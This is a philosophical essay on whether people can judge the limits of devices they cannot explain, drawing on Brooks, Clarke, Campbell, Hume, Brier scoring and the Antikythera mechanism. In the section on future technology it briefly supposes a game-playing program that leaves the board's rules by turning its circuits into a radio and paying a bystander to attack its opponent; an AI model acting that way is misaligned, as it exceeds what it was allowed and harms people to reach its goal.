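# Can people judge the limits of systems whose mechanisms they cannot model?

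## What does it mean to judge a system's limits without knowing how it works?

Most people who use a technology cannot explain how it works, yet they constantly judge what it can and cannot do. A phone's owner expects the battery to need charging tonight. A passenger trusts a lift to carry eight people but would not trust it with eighty. Philosophers who study knowledge, psychologists, and engineers who must judge equipment they cannot open have all asked whether such judgements deserve any confidence. Someone who understands a machine can work out what it would do in a situation nobody has tried. Everyone else has to rely on the word of people who do understand it, trials of the machine itself, or general laws that hold for every machine.

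### Mechanisms, models and black boxes

A mechanism consists of a system's parts and the way they interact to produce what the system does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes a similar minimal definition as broadly accepted. Each mechanism is responsible for something in particular that the system does. A phone, for example, has one mechanism for receiving radio signals and another for storing charge, and a person may understand how the battery works without understanding the radio.

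A model is a representation of a mechanism, and the two are easy to confuse. A model of a phone can be in somebody's head, in a diagram or in a set of equations. The philosopher James Woodward, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that an acceptable model must let its user see how the output would change if someone altered an input or changed a part. "The battery stores energy" doesn't meet this condition, because it allows no prediction. An owner who knows that the battery holds 15 watt-hours and that the phone draws one watt on average can calculate that the phone will run for 15 hours. The owner can also calculate, without a month-long test, that the battery would last 30 days only if the average draw fell to about a fiftieth of a watt.

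A black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby developed a theory of black boxes in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), for cases in which an observer cannot directly access the whole system. According to the online notes *The Black Box*, his chapter on the subject starts with an engineer who must work out what is wrong with a sealed bomb-sight without opening it, by applying signals to the input terminals and recording the output. Philosophers of science call the resulting description a phenomenal model. It can be very accurate within the tested range, meaning the conditions and tasks on which someone has observed the system. But it contains no information about the system's internal workings from which to derive its behavior beyond that range.

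Whether something is a black box depends on who is looking. The same phone is one to its owner and not to the engineer who designed its radio. (Philosophers have a related term, epistemic opacity, for a process when a given person does not know all the steps that matter for trusting its result.)

### Four scopes of limit

"This phone can't get a signal" and "nothing can send a signal faster than light" both state limits, but evidence for one is almost worthless as evidence for the other. The American philosopher David Lewis (1976) explained in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* that saying something can happen means it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts. Including more facts leaves fewer possibilities. Unlike an ape, Lewis had a larynx and nervous system that allowed him to speak Finnish, so in that sense he could speak it. But he could not speak it if the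 relevant facts also included his lack of training.

Applying the same procedure to a phone gives limits of four scopes. If we hold only the laws of nature fixed, the limit covers everything in nature. No phone will ever send a signal faster than light, for example. If we add the facts about a kind of technology, the limit covers every version of it, including those nobody has built yet. Seawater absorbs phones' radio waves within a very short distance, so no phone that relies on those waves will make a call from the seabed. If we add the facts about one design, the limit covers every phone of that model, none of which can run for a month without charging. If we also add the condition and location of one phone at one moment, the limit covers only that phone at that moment, as when it has no signal in a tunnel.

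Each step down the list adds facts and removes none, so a limit at one level also applies at every level below it, but not necessarily at those above. No design can do what nature forbids, but this phone may be able to do something a minute from now that it cannot do in the tunnel. Many mistakes about technology come from moving a limit up the list without noticing. Someone who said in 2005 that phones could not film in high definition was right about the designs in the shops but wrong about phones in general.

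Limits on a kind are the hardest of the four to state precisely, because they depend on where one draws the boundary of the kind. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, gives an example: the rules of chemistry are so well established that no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. This is a limit on chemistry but not on nature, since nuclear reactions can make gold. A person who had heard only that "you can't turn lead into gold" would not know whether the claim was about chemistry or about nature.

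Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions for people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which requires a racquet, a ball and a place to stand. The article reserves "ability" for agents and describes objects as having "dispositions" and other powers, but the distinction applies to objects too. A phone in a tunnel has the general ability to make calls but lacks the specific one. Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* points out that "general" can also refer to how wide a range of circumstances an ability extends to. A satellite phone and an ordinary one both have the general ability to make calls, but the satellite phone can make them from many more places.

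Lewis's account needs some repair before we can use it here. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that logical compatibility alone is far too weak a test of ability, since it is logically consistent for a man who never studied Finnish, or even an ape, to speak it. He also notes that speaking Finnish is compatible with the fact that Trump is President, which gives nobody the ability to speak it. Both objections seem right, and together they suggest that the facts held fixed must include the laws of nature and must bear on the task. Garrett also passes on a complaint from James Van Cleve that a man menaced by a crocodile wants to know whether he can escape, and "relative to some facts yes, relative to others no" is no help to him. But the man needs an answer at the narrowest scope, about himself and this crocodile now, so the complaint is a good reason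 for always stating the scope and a weaker reason for thinking that there is only one.

### Three ways of lacking a model

People may be unable to model a mechanism for very different reasons. The most common is that they haven't learned how it works. A phone's owner who has never studied electronics could learn the concepts from a course or a textbook, just as Lewis could have learned Finnish but hadn't.

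A person may instead lack the scientific ideas needed to explain the mechanism, a condition we can call "missing concepts". *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person from the 10th century who wants to cool a house. This person understands the problem and can propose sensible answers, such as diverting a stream through the living room. But if they arrived by chance at the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they do not know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Being told these facts would help, but it is not obvious that more intelligence would. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, which moves the story to the 11th century, adds that the observers fail to recognise the sketch as a solution if nobody runs the machine for them. In front of a working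 air conditioner, they would feel the cold air and know that it cools, but still not know why. The stories about Isaac Newton and a smartphone also depend on missing concepts.

The last possibility is being unable to grasp the mechanism at all. Unlike the medieval householder, who was limited by the science of the time, a chimpanzee is limited by its own mind and will not understand an air conditioner after any amount of explanation.

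The owner can overcome their ignorance by studying, the householder would need new ideas, and the chimpanzee cannot overcome its ignorance at all. These kinds of ignorance may be hard to tell apart from the inside, though, because a person who lacks a concept usually also lacks the means to notice that it is missing. The householder with the blueprint would probably feel quite sure it was useless, whereas the owner at least knows there are engineers to ask.

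### What a success proves and what a failure proves

A single success is stronger evidence about a system's limits than a single failure. If a phone runs for a month on one charge, then phones can do that. If it dies after two days, we learn only that this phone lasted two days under those conditions. The battery may have been old, or the weather cold. Lewis makes the same point about a marksman who misses an easy target: "We often try and fail to do what we are able to do." Success can take luck as well as ability, and a person can be unlucky without losing the ability.

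If one specimen succeeds once, that shows that its design can do the thing, and therefore that the kind of technology can and that nature allows it. A failure establishes something only about that specimen at that moment, and leaves open what the design, the technology and nature allow. Philosophers who study dispositions give an example of how a failed test can mislead. A crystal glass packed in polystyrene foam does not break when struck, because the packing masks its fragility without removing it. A tester who could not see the foam would wrongly report that the glass was sturdy.

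A single success shows that a system can produce a result, but not that it can do so reliably. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, whose examples the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. The throw shows that a hit was possible, but it would be odd to conclude that the player has the ability to hit the bull. In Kenny's other example, anyone can draw a card that is either red or black from a pack on request, but someone who draws a red card this way has not shown that they can draw red when asked. The sense of ability that matters to a person relying on a machine is closer to the one defended by the philosopher Romy Jaster, on which an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations. Judging this requires a track record of successes and failures within the tested range, and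 a single trial provides very little evidence.

Repeated failures are evidence of a limit. If a hundred phones of one type all die within three days, in warm and cold rooms, with old and new batteries, then a phone of that type is very unlikely to run for a month. But this evidence only covers similar conditions, and concluding that the phone cannot run for a month still requires either a model of how it works or a law that rules it out.

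These facts affect the two errors people can make when judging a system's limits, which are believing it can do something it cannot (an overestimate) and believing it cannot do something it can (an underestimate). A single demonstration disproves an underestimate, but an overestimate can survive many failures because its defender can always say that the conditions were not yet right, and is sometimes correct.

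### Scoring a judgement

People usually have some degree of confidence in their judgements about machines, and a fair assessment of those judgements has to take it into account. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person says they are "80% sure", they are right about 80% of the time.

The standard way to score such statements comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters at the United States Weather Bureau could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. For yes/no claims the usual modern version is:

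Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his own figures run from 0 to 2, twice as high.)

A judge might read ten yes/no claims about an unfamiliar device, such as "it works under water" or "it can run for a week." For each claim, the judge answers yes or no and states the probability that the answer is right.

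- A judge who says 50% every time is off by 0.5 on every claim, whatever the truth turns out to be. The square of 0.5 is 0.25, and so is the score.
- A judge who says 90% every time and is right eight times is off by 0.1 on eight claims and by 0.9 on two. The squares add up to 0.08 + 1.62 = 1.70, for a score of 0.17.
- A judge who says 90% every time and is right five times has squares of 0.05 + 4.05 = 4.10, for a score of 0.41.

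The last judge does much worse than the first, although neither could judge these ten claims better than chance. The whole difference comes from unfounded confidence. Brier remarked that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". If a judge always states the probability p and is right in a share q of the cases, the score equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures miscalibration and is zero when p equals q. For the judge who said 90% and was right half the time, it is 0.16, on top of the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. Always saying 90% beats always saying 50% only for someone who is right more than 70% of the time, and always claiming certainty does so only for someone who is right more than 75% of the time.

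An ignorant judge can do better than saying 50%. In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart but knew that it rains about three times in ten should say 30% every time, and would score 0.21 on the modern scale. The forecaster in the example, who had some skill, scored about 0.095. A person with no model of a device is often like the forecaster who knows only how often it rains. They may know roughly how often similar devices live up to the claims on the box, which helps them judge this one.

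Calibration is also not enough to make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Brier held that the most useful forecasts are generally those near zero or one, provided that they prove correct. A worked example by the forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa checks this by sorting 64 predictions by their stated probability. Events given a probability of 75% happened 75% of the time, but two of the eight events given a probability of zero also happened. The overall score of 0.199 looks respectable despite these failures, so the forecasts of zero are the first ones to check when judging limits.

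This kind of scoring needs claims that some event will settle. We will know by Friday whether "This phone will last until Friday" is true. A claim that no phone of any future design will ever do a certain thing can be proved wrong by a phone that does it, but it can never be confirmed, because a later phone might still do it. The track records people can build as judges of limits therefore come mostly from claims about individual devices and designs, while many of the boldest claims are about whole kinds of technology.

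## What do the stories about visitors from the past show?

Several writers have imagined a clever person who must judge a machine or a report from a world whose science they do not know. This person is often a famous scientist, so that nobody can blame their failure on stupidity. The stories make a vivid case that a person who lacks the relevant concepts cannot judge limits at all, although the writers used them for quite different purposes.

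### Machines that arrive too early

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) imagines bringing Isaac Newton forward from the late 17th century to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. In the version that MIT Technology Review published, Newton watches a film of the English countryside, hears church music he already knows, and zooms in on the pages of his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Brooks thinks Newton could not explain even roughly how the device did this. Newton had shown that white light contains all the colors, but he never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy. He lived a century before Michael Faraday's birth and had no scientific understanding of electricity.

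Brooks then shows him the phone's torch, camera, mirror, step counter and calculator, and a conversation with someone on the other side of the world, and asks what else Newton might expect it to do. Newton would not know about charging, so he might think that the phone works forever, as a prism does. He might also think that if it can make light without fire, perhaps it can turn lead into gold. Brooks meant this as a warning about debates on future AI, in which people kept telling him that he did not understand how powerful it would be. He concluded that once an imagined technology looks like magic, no observation could prove any claim about it wrong.

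He took the comparison with magic from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose third law is that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." According to SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*, Clarke first published it in a letter to the journal *Science* in January 1968 and added it to his book *Profiles of the Future* in 1973. The letter, which a reader quotes in Why Evolution Is True's *Crowdsourcing Clarke's Third Law* (2014), was about UFOs, machines that nobody had been able to examine.

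*Hazards of Prophecy* (Clarke, 1962) had made a more careful argument earlier. Clarke imagined showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. He thought all four would understand a diesel engine, a car, a steam turbine or a helicopter once they had got over the quality of the metalwork. But a television, a computer, a nuclear reactor or a radar set would baffle them, however intelligent or well educated they were, because they had no concepts that would help them make sense of electron beams or atomic fission. Clarke insisted that the difference was not one of complexity. An early atomic bomb was in principle only two lumps of metal brought together, yet it would have puzzled Archimedes far more than a helicopter. As training, Clarke wanted anyone who hoped to foresee the future to ask first how much of the technology of Clarke's day the best scientists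 of about 1900 could have understood.

John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, argued in a 1948 editorial that technology had recently become too advanced to copy from a captured device (reprinted in History Scribbler's *No Copying Allowed*, 2014). In a stock plot of the time, the hero captured an enemy device, took it home and put it into production. Campbell imagines a guided missile from his own day landing, ninety percent intact, in a cornfield near an American air base in about 1920. Its engine is an athodyd, or ramjet, a tube open at both ends. The missile's speed forces air in at the front, fuel burns inside, and hot gas rushes out at the back.

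Ramjets don't work at low speed, and Campbell's needs at least 250 miles per hour to start. He says nothing on Earth could reach that speed in 1920, and the bomber that should have launched the missile did not come with it. When the experts fill the tanks, they get a hot fire that they must put out before it ruins the tube. They report that the tube can't be the engine. Almost the only thing they learn to make from the missile is a good small resistor.

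The story of the medieval householder who cannot understand an air conditioner's blueprint comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in his work for Arbital to explain "strong uncontainability". An agent is strongly uncontainable for an observer if it knows facts the observer does not, and can use them to form plans the observer would not recognise as good even after seeing them. Brooks concludes from a similar story that we should distrust people who credit future AI with unlimited powers. Yudkowsky draws almost the opposite lesson, that we should distrust our own lists of what a more knowledgeable agent could do.

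### The king who would not believe in ice

Philosophers told similar stories long before phones existed, but about travellers' reports instead of machines. John Locke described a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam about Holland. The king believed him until he said that the water there sometimes grew so hard in cold weather that people walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. "Now I am sure you lie," the king replied. Locke was explaining that a claim's probability rests on its agreement with our own experience and on the testimony of other people. In the king's case, the ambassador's testimony conflicted with a lifetime's experience.

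In *Of Miracles*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume turned the king into an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume held that the prince "reasoned justly", since the reports concerned conditions he had never met and it took very strong testimony to persuade him. Hume was arguing that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous still, so he had to explain why the same reasoning did not rule out ice. He answered in a note that the people of Sumatra have always seen water liquid in their own climate but have never seen it in a Russian winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what would happen to it there.

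It may seem odd to praise the prince for disbelief and then say he could not be positive, but both can be right. Suppose the prince thinks there is one chance in a thousand that water ever turns solid. Suppose also that a traveller is 45 times as likely to report ice if it exists as if it does not. (I.e. the traveller is fairly honest, though travellers do invent things. The numbers are only an illustration.) The odds start at 1 to 999, and each independent report multiplies them by 45:

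- After one report the odds are 45 to 999, and the probability of ice is about 4%.
- After two reports the odds are 2,025 to 999, and the probability is about 67%.
- After three reports the odds are 91,125 to 999, and the probability is about 99%.

This prince is right to doubt the first traveller and to believe the third. But a king who considers ice impossible starts with odds of zero, and multiplying zero by 45 still gives zero, so even a thousand travellers could not convince him. The king of Siam appears to have been in that position. He was so certain about water that he treated the report as proof of the ambassador's dishonesty. The calculation assumes that the travellers are independent, so three sailors who repeat the same rumour count as one.

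Critics of Hume have also pointed out that the prince had more evidence than Hume allowed. Hume thought that analogy gave the prince reason to doubt that water could freeze, because water hardens all at once instead of thickening gradually as it cools. But the prince had presumably seen molten metal set and steam turn to water. Even without the concept of a freezing point, he could have taken either as some evidence that cold changes the form of things.

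### The argument that the stories suggest

None of these authors sets out the whole argument, but the stories about machines suggest something like this:

1. The visitor cannot explain how the device works.
2. Nobody who cannot explain how a device works can tell what it cannot do.
3. So the visitor cannot tell what the device cannot do.
4. We stand to the technology of the future as the visitor stands to the device.
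5. So we cannot tell what the technology of the future will be unable to do.

Brooks comes closest to defending the whole argument. Campbell only asked whether experts could understand and copy a missile, and Clarke mostly asked how far anyone's imagination can reach. Brooks added the inference that people who cannot explain a system cannot tell its limits, which I think is the weakest part of the argument.

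### How much do the visitors fail to understand?

It is true that the visitors cannot explain the device as a whole, but they can explain some of its parts. Campbell goes into enough detail to show this:

| Part of the missile | Could the experts tell what it did? | Could they explain it? | Could they copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small resistors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Printed circuits | Yes | Yes | No |
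| High-frequency oscillator | Yes | Yes, eventually | No |
| Germanium amplifiers | Yes | No | No |
| Open-ended engine | No | No | No |

The germanium amplifiers, which we would call transistors, matter most here. The experts opened them and found what looked like crystal detectors, a familiar part of early radios. Detectors should not amplify, but these did, and the experts could not explain why. Their own purified germanium did not work because they didn't know that it needed the right amount of the right impurity. But they knew what the part did because they had measured it. They could also have measured the strongest signal it would take before it failed, and so learned one of its limits without knowing how it worked.

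Newton would also be in a mixed position, because his partial model supports a limit on the phone's camera but not on every possible machine. He built telescopes, so he should soon have understood the camera's lens. Because he knew how light travels, he could say with some confidence, and correctly, that the camera will not photograph the far side of a stone wall. He would be wrong if he said that no machine could ever make an image through solid matter, since X-ray machines do. Clarke gives the discovery of X-rays in 1895 as the first sign that the common-sense picture of the universe was mistaken.

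Clarke's two classes of machine are not entirely separate. He concedes that Leonardo and the others would feel at home with a car only if they didn't look too closely at its electrical and control systems. They would understand some parts of the car and not others. The same is probably true of most machines, and a visitor may be able to judge the limits that depend on the parts he understands.

### What the visitors are not allowed to do

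Newton in the chapel lacks the concepts he needs, and he also has only a few minutes with the phone and nobody to ask, even though the person who handed it to him knows all about chargers. Brooks retold the story in a 2018 interview (Econlib, 2018) and remarked that a phone goes dead after a few hours of continuous use. If Newton kept the phone overnight with the film playing, he would see it go dead before morning. If his host also lent him a charger, he would learn within a week how much use he could get from a night of charging. He would still have no idea what electricity was, but people who use phones today may know little more about their batteries than he would.

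Experimenting would help Newton much less in finding out whether the phone can make gold. He could lay it on a piece of lead and touch every icon without changing the lead, but he might suspect that he had missed some command. Using a phone reveals that its battery runs out, but not that phones cannot make gold. To establish that, he would have to ask someone who knew or learn some chemistry. So the claim that people cannot judge limits without an explanation is false for limits that show up in use, and much more plausible for those that don't.

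Newton also sees an unrepresentative sample of what the phone does, because Brooks shows him about a dozen successes and no failures. Anyone would have trouble guessing from that where the failures begin, even with a degree in physics. If Brooks had also asked the phone to boil water, lift a chair and light up the whole of Cambridge, Newton might have noticed that it seemed to be good with pictures, sounds and numbers and useless with heavy objects. He would still have had no model of the mechanism, but the idea that the phone could make gold would have seemed much less likely.

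The visitors overestimate some things and underestimate others, and their lack of a model doesn't explain this on its own. Newton overestimates the phone. Campbell's experts underestimate the engine, the king underestimates how hard water can get, and the householder underestimates the air conditioner. The direction of the mistake seems to depend on what each of them saw. Newton only saw the phone work, while the experts tried the engine on the ground and saw it fail. The king and the householder had seen nothing, and they judged a description by how much it resembled things they knew.

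The experts had better evidence than they used, though. Observers at the air base had reported the missile flying at 950 to 1,000 miles per hour, so the experts should have concluded that something in the missile, or something that launched it, could produce that speed. The tube was the only candidate on board. They could not have worked out the ramjet from this, but they could have written "possibly an engine, under conditions we do not know" instead of ruling out an engine. Ruling something out without justification can also be dangerous. Campbell added that if the missile had carried an atomic warhead, the physicists would certainly have killed themselves by bringing its two lumps of metal too close together.

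### Conditions that nobody thought to vary

A better reason to be pessimistic about the visitors is that each of them errs by overlooking a condition that had never varied enough in their experience for them to notice that it mattered. For the prince it was temperature, for Campbell's experts it was the speed of the air entering the tube, and for Newton it is the battery's charge and, even more, the network.

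When Newton speaks to someone across the world from the chapel, the phone does a small part of the work. Radio masts, cables and computers elsewhere do the rest, and he can't see them. Suppose he takes the phone home to the 17th century with a full battery. The torch, camera and calculator still work, but the calls and web pages stop, though nothing in the phone has changed. In the chapel, all of these features looked alike to Newton, because each time he touched a small picture and something marvellous happened. He had no way to tell which ones would still work at home.

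An engineer with a model of the phone could tell in a few seconds, without travelling anywhere, which of its functions depend on something outside it. Newton could not make up for lacking that model by making more successful calls from the chapel, though trials in other places might help. If he carried the phone into a deep enough cellar, he might find that the calls failed and the torch still worked, and he could reasonably wonder whether the calls needed something from outside. But the list of things he might try is endless, and he would have no more reason to think of the cellar than to test whether the phone works on Sundays.

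Hume's note about Sumatra has the same problem. He allows us to expect the same result when "all the circumstances are the same", but they never all are, and experience does not show us which ones matter. The prince wrongly assumed that temperature made no difference, but before he had heard of ice, he had no more reason to single out temperature than many other circumstances.

### A machine with no maker to ask

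The Antikythera mechanism is a real device that reached people without its maker or a manual. Sponge divers found an ancient shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera in 1900, and the mechanism came up from it as lumps of corroded bronze with gear wheels inside. It is about two thousand years old. Much of it has not survived, and some early investigators took it for an astrolabe, an instrument for measuring the positions of stars.

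Later investigators worked out what it did mainly by counting teeth. When one gear wheel drives another, the number of teeth on the first divided by the number on the second gives the number of turns that the second makes for each turn of the first. In the 1970s the historian Derek de Solla Price used X-ray images to trace a train of six wheels from one that turned once a year. In his reconstruction a wheel of 64 teeth drives one of 38, a wheel of 48 on the same axle drives one of 24, and a wheel of 127 on that axle drives one of 32:

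64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19

The last wheel turns 254 times in 19 years. Measured against the stars, the moon circles the sky 254 times in almost exactly 19 years, so Price concluded that this gear train drove a pointer for the moon. He could not count every tooth exactly because the wheels are damaged, and he chose the numbers partly because they gave a cycle he recognised. Someone who had never heard of the 19-year cycle would have seen the ratio only as a fraction.

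More detailed X-ray scans in 2005 revealed further inscriptions and supported a count of 223 teeth for another wheel. Eclipses repeat after 223 lunar months, and a spiral dial on the back has a division for each of those months. Researchers learned from the inscriptions some of what a living informant would have told them. They still use the scans, and *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front dial parts* (2025) draws on X-ray data from the fragments.

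This work also lets researchers ask about limits that nobody has observed, without running the original for decades, which would be impossible. The match between the moon and the 19-year cycle is slightly off, so the moon's pointer would drift by about one degree every 19 years even if every gear tooth were perfect. The teeth were not perfect, and *Reconstructing the lost eclipse events of the Saros spiral* (2022) examines how errors in the gearing would have moved the pointers.

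The Antikythera Mechanism does not refute the stories. Its investigators had no maker to ask, but they understood gears and astronomy, and they had X-rays and more than a century to work. They were in roughly the position of Clarke's Leonardo in front of a helicopter. The case shows that people can work out most of how a device works without an informant, provided that they already have the concepts. The remaining disputes are largely about what is missing. *Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?* (2024) discusses whether it was a mechanical planetarium or a calculator of solar and lunar time, and tries to reconstruct lost parts. Campbell's experts had a similar problem with the bomber.

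### From a device in the hand to one nobody has built

The stories matter for the future only if we resemble the visitors, and in one respect we are worse off, because we cannot test a machine that does not exist yet or ask its owner about it. Newton has the phone and can test it by dropping it, leaving it running or taking it into the cellar.

People have made the visitors' mistakes about future inventions. Clarke cites the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies substances from their light, proved him wrong, and within half a century of his death almost all of astronomy was astrophysics. Clarke also quotes a biographer of Charles Babbage, the 19th-century inventor who designed a computer made of cogs. The biographer wrote that the machine would doubtless remain "a theoretical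 possibility" forever. Nobody has completed that engine, but he was wrong about computers. Both men assumed that the limits of the techniques they knew would apply to all future techniques.

The stories don't show how often people make this mistake, because their authors chose the endings. Brooks knows that the phone works, and Locke knew about ice. No one tells the story of the king who refused to believe in a sea monster and was right. Hume complained that people greedily accept travellers' tales of "sea and land monsters", and a king who believed every such tale would have believed in ice but also in many monsters. The stories show that a reasonable "no" can be wrong, but to know how much to trust one, we would also need to count the times it was right.

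The inductive argument on the other side is that people in every past century lacked concepts that later proved essential, and it would be strange if we were the first to have them all. This seems right to me, and it is a good reason not to be certain, but it doesn't follow that we can't set any limits. A beginner can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, as Arbital points out, but does know that it won't upset the board. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. Here people can bound the result without foreseeing the moves, because the rules leave so few possibilities. These limits hold only as long as nothing outside the game can affect it, and Yudkowsky worries that every game takes place inside a much larger world. A program that could turn its circuits into a radio and pay a bystander to attack its opponent would have options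 that aren't on the board.

A version on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) replaces Newton with a chimp, which climbs a tree and feels safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The podcast attributes this argument to people who speculate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They use it to answer the objection that nobody, however clever, can do what is physically impossible. They reply that everything looks physically impossible to a mind that is far enough behind. But the chimp had only failed to think of any way up except climbing, and had no physical law that ruled out helicopters. Its mistake is a good reason to distrust "I can't see how anyone could do that", but a much weaker reason to distrust a limit derived from a well-tested law.

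Brooks also claims that talk of magical technology can't be falsified. I think he confuses not understanding a device with not having one. The phone would seem like magic to Newton, yet his belief that it would run forever would be disproved by the next morning. Claims about future AI are hard to refute because there is nothing to test yet, and often because they name no task or date. The claim that an AI system will do a particular task by the end of 2030 can be falsified even if nobody understands how such a system would work, whereas someone who says "AI will do it one day" can always wait longer.

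In an interview transcribed by Econlib, Brooks is right to complain about opponents who answer every limit he suggests by insisting that AI will be more powerful than he can imagine. His host, the economist Russ Roberts, compares this to a medieval view of God, on which anything you think God can't do must be a mistake. Someone who argues like that has stopped using evidence. But when Roberts adds "they could be right", Brooks can only reply that humans have limits and so does everything they have ever developed. That is true, but it doesn't show where a future machine's limits will be, and a machine with many limits could still do everything Brooks's opponents fear.

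Not knowing a system's limit is therefore not evidence that the limit is low or that there is none. Newton doesn't know how long the phone will run, which gives him no reason to guess either "forever" or "a minute". He would have to reason from something else, probably from things he already knew. Brooks has him think of a prism, which never runs out. But Newton also knew candles, which burn down in a few hours, and clocks, which stop unless somebody winds them. If he had thought of a clock, he might have guessed correctly that the phone needed something from its owner every day, without understanding anything about batteries. He couldn't tell from the phone which comparison to choose, at least until he had left it on long enough to run down.

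## How do people know the limits of everyday devices they cannot explain?

Most people who own a phone could not explain to Isaac Newton how it works, yet none of them expects it to turn lead into gold. Unlike Newton in the stories about visitors from the past, they can tell what a phone cannot do. This is the strongest objection to the argument behind those stories, which is that people must be able to explain a device to know its limits.

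In psychologists' tests of how well people understand the things they use, most people knew less than they thought. This counts against one possible defense of the argument, that owners have a rough model of their phones from school and years of use.

### How little owners can explain

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil ran the best-known of these tests in 2002, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. They first taught participants to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote an explanation in which each step had to cause the next, and rated their understanding again. They then answered a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could get right,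 read an expert's explanation and gave a final rating.

People's first ratings of their own understanding were near the middle of the scale on average, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*. The ratings fell after people tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the names of capital cities, the plots of films and the steps of a recipe, so it is not just general overconfidence. Ratings fell less, but still significantly, when participants knew in advance that they would have to explain, Rozenblit and Keil report in a passage quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015).

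One plausible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. Someone who can always find the right button may well feel that they understand the speaker.

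Later experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that explaining one thing can also expose the illusion about an unrelated thing, which suggests that a failed explanation makes people more modest in general. A Berkeley thesis, *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate*, disputes the claim that the illusion is confined to certain subjects. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that a fall in self-ratings shows only that people changed their minds about themselves, and finding out what they actually knew required checking their answers.

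In 2006, the psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested what people know about bicycles. She gave them an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. In case they were bad at drawing, she also asked them to pick the correct version of each part from four pictures. She counted only mistakes that would have seriously impaired a real bicycle.

| Participants | Number | Made a mistake in drawing | Chose a wrong picture |
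|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in front of them | 58 | 16% | 12% |

The hint about function did not help. Lawson attributed the higher error rate in the group that received it mostly to a different mix of participants. Almost all of the people who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride. Many of them made serious mistakes, but their self-ratings barely fell after the test, from 4.6 to 4.5 out of 7 in the first group.

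The most common mistake was in the chain, which people usually looped around both wheels. A bicycle built like that could not turn a corner, because the chain would have to stretch. Presumably none of these people believed that bicycles can't turn corners, since they had ridden bicycles and watched other people ride them. But when Lawson asked about the mechanism, they drew one that contradicted what they knew. If they had derived the bicycle's limits from that drawing, they would have got the limits wrong.

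With many devices, many people are not relying on a model of the mechanism, even an unspoken one. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay explanations as remarkably coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists may not be so different. Yet people mostly use bicycles, zippers and phones without nasty surprises, so their knowledge of limits must come from somewhere else.

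### Predicting a device from its purpose

One way to predict what a device will do is to ask what it is for and assume that it will do that. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the design stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which you use the laws of physics to work out what the device's parts will do. In his example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether there is a spring or a battery inside.

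The design stance explains how people know what a phone can do, but it isn't obvious how they could use it to work out what a phone can't do. Knowing that a phone is for calls, messages and pictures doesn't rule out that it can also make gold. For that, the owner needs the further premise that somebody would have mentioned it. If phones could make gold, manufacturers would advertise it, owners would be doing it, and the price of gold would have collapsed. None of this has happened, so the owner can be extremely confident that phones don't make gold, despite having no idea how they work.

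This argument works well only for abilities that people would want, notice and talk about, which leaves out the many things no one has any reason to try. An owner who reasoned this way might also underestimate a phone by assuming it can't do something merely because nobody sells it for that purpose.

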